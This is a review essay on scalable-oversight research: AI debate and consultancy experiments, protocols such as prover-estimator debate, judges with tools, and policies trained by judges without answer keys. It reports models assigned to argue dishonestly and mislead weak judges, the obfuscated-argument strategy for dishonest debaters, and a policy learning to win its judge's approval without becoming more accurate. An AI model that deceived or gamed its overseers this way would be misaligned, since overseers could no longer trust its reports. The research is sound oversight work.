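After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while consultants tended to quote less. Competition seems to have taught the models to provide evidence, even if it didn't teach them to rebut each other effectively. The debaters still argued for whichever answer they were assigned, so training made the judge more accurate without making the models more truthful. A speaker from the New York University group makes the same distinction in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* and says that researchers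 really want more truthful models.

### Finding evidence or judging arguments?

The main objection to all these positive results is that debate may simply help the judge by finding the relevant lines in a story the judge hasn't read. The judge can rely on those quotations as well as on the arguments, although *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defends its use of the same setup on the grounds that a judge without the text must rely solely on the quality of the arguments.

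Khan and colleagues tested how arguments and quotes affect the accuracy of a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The judge was least accurate when debaters could only argue, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. Adding arguments to the quotes made the judge less accurate because it gave the side with the wrong answer more opportunity to mislead. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway because people find debates that include them more natural to read.

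QuALITY probably encourages this. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark paper on long texts, found that extracting the right paragraphs was enough to solve most of QuALITY's questions. Michael and colleagues tried to avoid such questions by keeping only those that needed more than a sentence or two of context. The task also limits how much the debaters can argue, because a long enough debate ends up quoting the whole story and the judge can then ignore them, as the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* points out.

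Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text, as we would expect if debate helps mostly by delivering evidence. In Parrish and colleagues' experiments, judges could skim the story, and the arguments gave them no additional help. Michael and colleagues suspect that those judges learned more from skimming than from the debaters, although their own debates also differed in being longer and interactive. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, debate did better than a judge without the article but not better than a judge with it.

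One reply is that real overseers often can't read the source. A QuALITY story takes 20 to 45 minutes to read, and a lawyer or scientist may face thousands of pages. Finding the decisive passage is a large part of the job, and an overseer who doesn't trust the model needs someone to look for what it left out. In the human consultancies, for example, consultants quoted plenty of text but still hid the lines that mattered.

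I'd accept this reply for people short of time if they have a source they trust and a way to check quotations against it. It is weaker for AI judges, which can often read the document themselves. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% with the story and about 76% with the debate, so withholding a text that fits in the judge's input lowers accuracy. Debate would have to prove useful on sources too large for the judge to read, and Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to those.

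## Does debate help when the judge can see the whole problem?

Any benefit from debate is smaller when the judge has the same material as the debaters, because the debaters can't reveal a passage the judge hasn't seen. The benefit also depends much more on the judge. Some weak models judge better after reading a critique, others judge worse, and people seem to improve.

| Experiment | Debaters had | Judge had | Use of ground truth |
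|---|---|---|---|
| Nine question sets | Question; article in three sets | Question, arguments; verified quotations in those three sets | Yardstick; ensured that one of two answers was right |
| Proposer and critic | Problem | Problem, proposed answer, critique | Yardstick |
| Science and technology claims | Two statements | Two statements, arguments | Yardstick; supplied one true statement per debate |
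| Disagreeing experts | Question | Question, discussion | Yardstick; selected questions that exactly one expert got right |

### With and without a hidden text

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of two-option questions. Three sets relied on an article hidden from the judge. The judge could see the whole problem in the other six, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides over three rounds, and four models served as judges.

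With a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. The results were mixed on the five text-only sets without one:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn from the debates, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. That leaves two judges whose results are informative, and debate helped them a little or not at all. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that developers fine-tune models to answer questions rather than to judge debates, so these judges may be poor stand-ins for people.

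More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate in Khan and colleagues' hidden-text experiments. Kenton and colleagues found only a weak version of this trend, mostly on questions with a hidden article. *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* (2024) reports that the trend did not appear in mathematics debates where the judge lacked only reasoning ability.

### Open consultancy and the proposer-critic format

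Open consultancy drops the rule that the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time and lets it defend its own answer. To approximate this, Kenton and colleagues kept only the consultancies where the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. Judges found the consultant equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

They also tried open debate, where one debater chooses its answer and an opponent must argue against it. Judges caught many more wrong choices this way but also rejected more right ones. On questions without a hidden text, overall accuracy was about the same as in open consultancy.

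In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also gave the opponent a choice. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether to agree with it. Both then argue their positions, and a weaker judge says whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The comparison is fairer because neither format forces a model to defend an answer it would reject.

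The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model must infer a rule from examples and produce the right grid. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect",

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of those verdicts that are right and *R* is the share of such answers that the judge finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 37.8%.

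| Task | Debater | Judge | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

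In the three successful pairings, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The drop in false positives matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the policy for a mistake. In the other two pairings, the experiment could have missed gains of up to 3 to 5 points.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. With only the solution and that message, the judge reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94–99% of cases in the successful pairings. Kenton and colleagues had also found that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Researchers could therefore get most of the benefit by asking for a single critique instead of running a full debate.

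### Why it worked for some judges

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps if two conditions hold. The critic must tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge does when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. For example, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 31% after debate. With only five pairings, the experiment can't show which condition matters more, or whether both simply reflect more capable models.

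In their post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues describe a success and a failure. In the success, the problem asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program rejected requests only when *s* was smaller than *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tested the supplied examples and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

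In the failed case, a critic correctly told the gpt-oss judge that a program gave the wrong output for *n* = 0. In its table of checks, the judge wrongly stated that the program had a special rule for zero, and it confidently dismissed the objection.

### Checking the critic or copying it?

The size of the gain depends a lot on how well the judge does without a critic. Elasky and colleagues reran the verdicts for the larger Qwen pairing with a stronger judge and with a simpler prompt. The table gives macro-F1 after consultancy and after debate.

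| Judge | Original prompt | Simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 69.2% → 83.3% | 77.4% → 84.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (same model as the critic) | 80.5% → 83.7% | 82.0% → 83.9% |

With a simpler judge prompt, the score after debate hardly changes, while the consultancy score rises by up to 13 points. The original prompt told the judge to be very sceptical, which made the smaller judge reject good solutions. About half of debate's 14-point gain over consultancy therefore came from a prompt that weakened the baseline. With the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the remaining gain is not statistically significant.

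In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was also within 3 points of the critic's, so using the critic's verdict directly would have given about the same result.

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues rewrote their post and changed the explanation. They kept the two conditions but now said a judge starts checking claims only above a capability level that varies by task. They also suggested the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" the critic. As evidence, they report that the judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall of 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong.

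These figures suggest that the judge didn't always copy the critic. There are only two possible verdicts, so a judge that did would have a recall of zero whenever the critic was wrong. Suppose the critic is right on 80 of 100 solutions, and treat recall as accuracy. The judge would then wrongly overrule the critic about 10 times and rightly overrule it about 9 times, so it would be making its own decisions without improving on the critic. The drop from 87.5% to 46.6% doesn't prove that the critic misled the judge, because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems.

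This leaves the overseer only about as reliable as its critic, which is a copy of the model being overseen. The experiment did not reward the critic for misleading the judge. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this format isn't adversarial and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues agreed that it isn't adversarial and plan to test versions in which training rewards the debaters.

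The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours debate because consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect would explain only about 1 point of the gain for the larger Qwen pairing on code. Debate's gains in plain accuracy in the three original successes were 7.6 to 10.9 points, all statistically significant.

### Mathematics and faulty answer keys

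The June rewrite added mathematics, bringing the count to gains over consultancy in five of eight comparisons. These are the macro-F1 scores for mathematics:

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1% | 53.5% | 70.9% | 69.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0% | 68.2% | 72.7% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 54.1% | 62.5% | 57.5% |

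Every judge did worse with consultancy than with the solution alone, apparently because the proposer's defence persuaded judges to agree. The gpt-oss pairing counts as a success because debate beat consultancy by about 6 points, but the judge did no better with debate than with the solution alone. Even open consultancy can therefore be too weak a baseline, and experimenters should also report how the judge does with just the solution.

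The mathematics labels covered only final answers, so a critic that rejects a solution because of a real error in its reasoning counts as wrong if the final answer is right. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues had found models reaching the right answer through bad reasoning, so they left mathematics out of the May paper.

Faulty labels may also have distorted an earlier study. In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks* (2026), Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. The worst cases were coding problems where two debaters had each written a wrong solution. The judge was right in 11% of those debates, compared with 62% of the consultancies. At the time, Elasky and Nakasako blamed judges for believing any plausible argument.

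The May paper instead cites errors in the benchmark as the cause. One task asked for a value for each day in a range, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January that means ten values, but the official test required nine. Both debaters returned ten values and the judge accepted them, which the benchmark counted as a mistake. An automated review found problems with 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

Faulty tests can't explain all of the earlier result, though, because debate also did worse than consultancy on ARC puzzles, which have an exact answer and no test suite. When GPT-5-mini proposed one solution and GPT-5-nano judged it, the figures were 72.6% for debate and 78.0% for consultancy. The judges' credulity probably contributed too.

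### What the judge already knew

Kenton and colleagues had the judge answer separately without help, to keep the judge's prior knowledge from affecting the result. Carro and colleagues (2026) instead questioned each judge immediately before and after the debate.

Let *a* be the share of judges who are right beforehand, *k* the share of wrong judges whom the debate corrects, and *r* the share of right judges whom it misleads. Then

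change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*k* − *ar*

With a separate baseline, experimenters can measure only the overall change. If they ask the same judge before and after the debate, they can also measure *k* and *r*, and so tell a debate that changed nobody's mind from one that misled as many judges as it corrected. But people may defend an answer they have already committed to, which would make debate look less useful.

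Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. For instance, judges had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated over three rounds, each defending one statement.

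| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of these changes, only the gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy didn't help people, who went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

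The AI judges had less room to improve than people, probably because they knew many of the facts from training. People gained more percentage points from debate, but on net it removed about 28% of their errors and 37% of GPT-5.2's. Their larger gain therefore doesn't mean they used the debates better than every AI judge. Still, people improved and none of the small open models did.

The human result is also less certain than it looks. The study's 507 human judges were spread across five protocols, and the percentages are consistent with a debate group of about 92. This group started below chance, so random answers after the debate would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. People who read a debate before discussing it in groups provide better evidence, because they started near chance. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before any discussion, although this gain was not significant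 after correction for multiple tests.

Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start with either a true or a false general belief about the topic. Debate hardly changed Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy, but it raised accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% for judges given the true belief and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% for those given the false one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro judges given the false belief, debate raised accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%. Some of these judges may simply have been following the instruction to hold a belief, so the results are weak evidence of how models revise their own beliefs.

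The debaters' knowledge matters too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that, in debates on moral and political questions, models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they already held. This favours the truth only if the debaters know it, so the false side might have the advantage on a question that a strong model gets wrong.

### Letting the experts settle it

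Another way to help a weak judge is to give it less to decide. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two strong models answered difficult multiple-choice questions. When they disagreed, each read the other's argument, identified the main point in dispute, and then kept its answer or switched. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns, and a weak judge gave the verdict. In the debate version, both models had to keep defending their first answers.

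The experiment used 620 questions that exactly one of the two experts had answered correctly. These are the average results:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both experts | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger expert's first answer | 64.6% |

Debate scored about 50%, no better than picking an expert by coin flip, since one expert was always right. Disagreement resolution did much better, but slightly worse than always trusting the stronger expert. In each pairing, the same model was stronger on all three question sets, so a few labelled questions would probably have been enough to identify it.

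The judge had little effect on the outcome. When the experts agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. This explains why the method helped the weakest judges and slightly hurt stronger ones. In one pairing of experts, it beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lost by 2.8 to 3.7 points with stronger ones. A stronger judge can sometimes work out which side of a debate is right, but it loses that chance when the experts settle on an answer first.

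Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest and warn that they may agree on a wrong answer. The selection of questions excludes cases where both experts start out wrong. An overseer without an answer key couldn't filter those cases out, and the experts' agreement on a wrong answer would look just as convincing as agreement on a right one.

### Do the findings conflict?

The judges' abilities can explain many of the differences. Debate didn't help Gemma 7B, Gemma 3 4B or Qwen3-4B, the smallest judges in three separate studies. It also added little when the judge was about as good as the critic. The clearest gains for AI judges were between these extremes, and Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability is moderate.

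People don't fit this pattern well, since their gap with Claude Opus 4.5 was presumably the largest in that study. A likely reason is that knowing a subject and following an argument are different abilities. Someone who has never heard of a technology can still notice that one side has answered an objection and the other hasn't. A small model may know more facts but be worse at noticing this. The debates on technology also told people things they didn't know, so they resemble the hidden-text experiments more than the coding debates do.

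The idea of a moderate gap is also too vague to predict much, because almost any result can be made to fit it afterwards. Elasky and colleagues propose conditions that are more useful because researchers can test them in advance. They recommend checking, before relying on debate, whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge. But that check requires correct labels for a sample of the target tasks, so researchers can't run it where nobody has an answer key.

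## Does it help to give the judge tools or a few checked facts?

A judge without an answer key may still be able to check a few facts or run a program. Tools have helped most where a short program can work out the verdict by itself. In one recent experiment, judges did worse when given a few checked facts, although in theory a handful of checks can settle a debate about a very large computation.

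| Experiment | Model being judged had | Judge had | Use of ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-estimator training | Story | Story; another AI settled the final claims | Yardstick; the other AI's verdicts replaced it as training signal |
| Invented worlds | Description of the world | Arguments, 0 to 20 answers from an AI with the description | Yardstick; supplied one right answer per debate |
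| School mathematics | Problem, sometimes a calculator | Problem, arguments | Yardstick; supplied one right answer per question |
| Judges with search and code | Prompt | Two responses, web search, code execution | Yardstick |
| Judges trained to run code | Prompt | Responses, code execution | Training signal and yardstick |

### How little a judge has to check

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) studied how often a debate needs human judgment. Suppose a model reviews all the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It writes down every step, including which studies it left out and why. A second model looks for a mistake and points to one step, and a person judges only that step. If the second model can find any mistake, checking a review of ten thousand steps takes the person no more work than checking a review of ten.

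People disagree about questions such as whether a study is badly flawed, so a second version asks the first model to predict how raters will vote. If it predicts that 75% will call a study flawed and its opponent objects, raters vote on that study. The first model wins if the result is close enough to 75%. The number of votes grows with *K*², where *K* measures how sensitive the conclusion is to the individual judgments. If every judgment's probability shifts by 1 point, the conclusion's probability shifts by at most *K* points. For a fixed *K*, the number of votes doesn't depend on the length of the work.

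That number can still be huge. With the constants in the published protocol, *K* = 1 requires about 20 million votes on the disputed step. Researchers rarely try to keep the constants low in proofs of this kind, so a practical version might need far fewer votes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a small number.

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues instead count every bit the judge reads, which they call debate query complexity. Alice writes out the result of each elementary step in a computation, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a computation with *s* steps, the judge needs

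log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

The first term is the number of bits the judge reads to find the step Bob is pointing to. The other three bits are that step's result and its two inputs. For a computation with a trillion steps, the judge would read about 43 bits, 40 of them to find the step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits.

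The 2026 result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is an open question whether real models would behave this way. The 2023 result allows for debaters with limited computing power but assumes they can accurately predict human judgments and write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. Neither result protects against a judge who is consistently wrong about the disputed step. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work in which such errors let dishonest debaters win.

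### When nobody can find the flaw

In the obfuscated arguments problem, a debater knows that an argument contains a mistake but can't find it. For example, a quick test can show that a 600-digit number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and deny that any range contains one. At least one denial is false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to identify it, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

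*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a form of debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover picks one of these probabilities, says whether it is too high or too low, and then splits that claim the same way. Human judgment settles the last claim. The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimator was. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true, and the prover then has little to gain from challenging any of them.

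This also makes an honest prover's task harder, because an estimator can defeat an argument by casting slight doubt on many of its parts. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions hold despite a few errors. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects the original definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so checking one at random exposes her at least 26% of the time. If she says only 50 do, one error is enough to overturn the claim, and a random check may have only a 2% chance of finding it. Bob can object that such an argument is too fragile, and Alice then loses.

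Claims can be nested, with each paper resting on 99 claims of its own. If Bob has a 1 in 4 chance of following the lie at each level, a debate three levels deep exposes it 1 time in 64. About 300 repetitions would expose it with 99% probability, while an exhaustive check would cover nearly a million claims. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other side does. The 2025 protocol has a weaker guarantee that holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by querying it.

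Many correct arguments are fragile, though, because a single wrong step would invalidate them. If one step of a 100-step mathematical proof is wrong, checking a step at random has only a 1% chance of finding the error, so the method saves no work over reading the whole proof.

### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, the reading task from the hidden-text experiments. The prover and estimator were copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for human judgment. Training adjusted the estimator's probabilities to match these stronger models' verdicts and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors.

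Neither model clearly learned. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou trace this to four assumptions:

| The theory assumes | What happened |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives accurate probabilities | Its errors fluctuated without steady improvement |
| The prover splits claims sensibly | Smaller claims drifted away from the original |
| Each side adapts to the other | The prover barely changed during training |
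| The final verdicts are reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

Guan and Hou call these failures structural, not merely due to scale, but the evidence for this is weak. They also tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the larger one took four days to run 120 training steps. They kept the debates shallow and never tested whether the protocol resists obfuscated arguments. A model that can't split a claim sensibly can't play the game, so the experiment provides little evidence about what stronger models would learn.

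### A few yes/no questions

An experiment from April 2026 tested how a judge uses a small supply of facts. Two copies of Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, debated questions about three invented continents, one side honestly and the other dishonestly. Both had a page-length description of the continent. The judge had only the debate, but it could ask whether the description supported particular claims. Another copy of the model looked them up and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

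| Questions allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| 8B judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Each result comes from 318 debates, except the one with 20 questions, which comes from 39. A judge with a 1.9% error rate would get all 39 right nearly half the time, so the 0.0% error rate doesn't show that 20 questions are better than none.

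The experimenter looked at debates that the judge got right without questions and wrong with them, and found two main causes of these new mistakes. The first was that the model answering the questions rejected a claim by the honest debater that was true or nearly true. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the group had paid but didn't mention a dispute, so the model should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". This caused about 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes. The second was that the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's whole case. This caused about 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes.

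The experimenter suspects that the first problem comes more from the design of the question-answering model than from a weakness of debate. The second problem seems more general, because people also trust someone too much after confirming a minor point. Debaters who can use verified quotations have a reason to show the judge the relevant passage, but here the judge had to know what to ask.

The 70B result is also limited because, without any questions, this judge was wrong in only about 6 of 318 debates, so extra facts could correct at most 6 verdicts but could spoil 312. Such high accuracy is also suspicious for a judge that knew nothing about these worlds. In the published sample question, the correct answer mentions a 60% loss of revenue and the wrong answer contains no figures, so the judge may have favoured the more specific answer. Testing the judge on the two answers alone, without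 a debate, could have revealed this bias. The 8B judge had much more room to improve and still got worse, so its result is more informative.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

To expose gullible judges that look accurate only because the model is honest, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose the agent score difference (ASD), which measures how much better a model does with the judge by arguing for the truth:

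ASD = ln(*p*ₜ) − ln(*p*ₗ)

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the model argues for it, and *p*ₗ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the model argues for that. Suppose one judge trusts almost everything and another checks:

| | Trusting judge | Checking judge |
|---|---|---|
| *p*ₜ | 95% | 80% |
| *p*ₗ | 95% | 40% |
| Average probability given to the correct answer, if the model is honest 90% of the time | 86% | 78% |
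| The same, if it is honest 50% of the time | 50% | 70% |
| ASD | 0 | 0.69 |

The trusting judge looks better while the model is mostly honest, but it gives the model no reason to stay honest, as its ASD of 0 shows.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the metric on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In practice they used a different scoring rule to avoid infinite values. By their formula, that version of the ASD is twice the gap between *p*ₜ and *p*ₗ, so halving their results gives the gap itself:

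| What the judge heard | Gap between *p*ₜ and *p*ₗ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 points |
| One argument | 61 points |
| One model that it could question | 14–18 points |
| Debate | 68–71 points |

The weak judge did much worse when it could question the model, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute to manipulation. Being able to ask questions didn't help a weak judge in the invented worlds either.

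Some of the arguing models had a calculator, but these averages don't separate them from the models without one. The calculator probably made little difference. Because the debaters would have calculators, the instructions for writing the false answers asked for conceptual mistakes instead of arithmetic slips. The metric also relies on models that lie because an experimenter told them to, and a model that had learned to deceive its judge might be more convincing.

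### Judges that run code or search the web

Tools let a judge check an answer without relying on a debater. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges web search and code execution and asked them to pick the better of two responses. These are the results for judges based on GPT-4o:

| Task | Without tools | With tools |
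|---|---|---|
| Competition programming | 38% | 72% |
| Long factual answers, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |

Without tools, the programming judge did worse than chance because it preferred GPT-4's faulty programs to the benchmark's correct solutions, possibly because it favoured their style. About 12 of the 34 points it gained with tools therefore only brought it up to chance. On factual answers, a more detailed prompt alone gave most of the benefit of web search. On hard arithmetic word problems, tools didn't beat the detailed prompt. On simple programming tasks, where GPT-4-class judges were already right over 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points.

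Smaller models may need training before they can use tools well. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained judges to write and run Python while comparing responses. The judges never saw a reference answer while judging, but training rewarded verdicts that matched the correct labels. The table shows the accuracy of a judge with 8 billion parameters:

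| Task | No tools | Tools, untrained | Tools, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following exact instructions | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% |
| Code, on *CodeJudgeBench* | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% |
| Graduate-level science | 57.3% | 56.0% | 58.5% |

The last column combines the effects of tools and training. To separate them, Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data without code execution. It did worse on reasoning and exact instructions but slightly better on chat and safety, so the tool helped where there was something to compute.

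### When a tool hands over the answer

The largest gain in that table came from tasks where a short program can reproduce the label. One prompt asked for a letter in capitals with at least 40 uses of "o". The trained judge wrote a few lines of code to count the o's and check the capitals, while the untrained judge without tools miscounted. The benchmark's labels come from the same kind of check, so the tool gave the judge nearly the whole answer. The judge hardly improved on graduate-level science questions, which a few lines of code can rarely settle.

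In programming tasks, a judge that can run the full official test suite has the ground truth, so it matters who wrote the tests. In Findeis and colleagues' experiment, the code tool could write its own tests, so the judge still depended on one of them including the input that breaks the program. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) doesn't let judges run code, partly because running large numbers of programs is expensive. This prevents the tests from leaking the ground truth, but it also means the benchmark measures judges under a restriction that many real overseers wouldn't have.

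## What does a model learn from a judge that has no answer key?

A policy trained by a judge that has no answer key learns to produce whatever the judge accepts, correct or not. In one experiment, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. In another, a judge without the answer key trained a policy about as well as the key did, but that judge was far larger than the policy and very good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

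| Experiment | Policy had | Judge had | Use of ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judged mathematics | Problem | Problem, answer | Yardstick; training signal in a control run |
| Selecting programs by score | Task | Task, program | Yardstick; visible tests supplied half of the score |
| Screening judges | Question | Question, answer | Yardstick; chose which changes to keep in most runs |
| Answering or abstaining | Question | Question, answer | Yardstick; training signal in comparison runs |
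| Calibrated judge | Problem | Problem, solution | Yardstick; 1,024 labels to adjust the judge |
| Judges taught by a stronger judge | Request | Request, response | None; the stronger judge's scores replaced it |

### The hidden audit

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) hid the correct answers from both the policy and the judge and used them only for measurement, a design known as a hidden audit. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote four answers to each grade-school mathematics problem and then judged them itself. Training favoured the answers the model had accepted over those it had rejected.

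After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new problems. It approved 93.8% of its own answers, up from 71.6%, but its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the key, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the approval rate did not rise. The judge's reward therefore caused the model to approve more of its answers without getting more of them right.

Accuracy was so low because Zhou made the model answer in a fixed format with its extended reasoning turned off. Zhou did this deliberately, because a policy that rarely makes mistakes has few to disguise. When models of several sizes could reason in full, they started at 76–88% accuracy, and approval ended up only 9–13 points above accuracy. The headline result applies to a policy at the edge of its ability, and this model normally wouldn't be there on such easy problems.

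The effect also appears with reasoning turned on. Wang let policies write out their working and tried 12 combinations of policy and judge. Accuracy never rose by more than 4 points on average, while the judge's approval rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

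### Where the gap comes from

The difference between the judge's approval and the policy's accuracy is the judge–truth gap. Let *a* be the policy's accuracy, *f* the judge's false-positive rate and *n* its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge accepts a share *a*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *a*)*f* of all answers. Subtracting *a* gives

gap = (1 − *a*)*f* − *an*

Before training, Zhou's policy had an accuracy of 0.209. The judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and 96.4% of correct ones, so *n* was 0.036:

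gap = 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 ≈ 0.51

This matches the measured difference, 0.716 − 0.209. The judge already overrated the policy by 51 points before training began, and training added another 23 points.

Since *f* can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − *a*. A policy with 20% accuracy can have a gap of up to 80 points, while one with 90% accuracy can have a gap of only 10. A bad judge can still produce a small gap. In one of Zhou's runs with full reasoning, the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers, but the gap was under 9 points because there were few wrong answers to accept. The gap can even be zero if the judge wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects.

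### Why more judges didn't help

Zhou had other models judge the same policy's answers before and after training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one run.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

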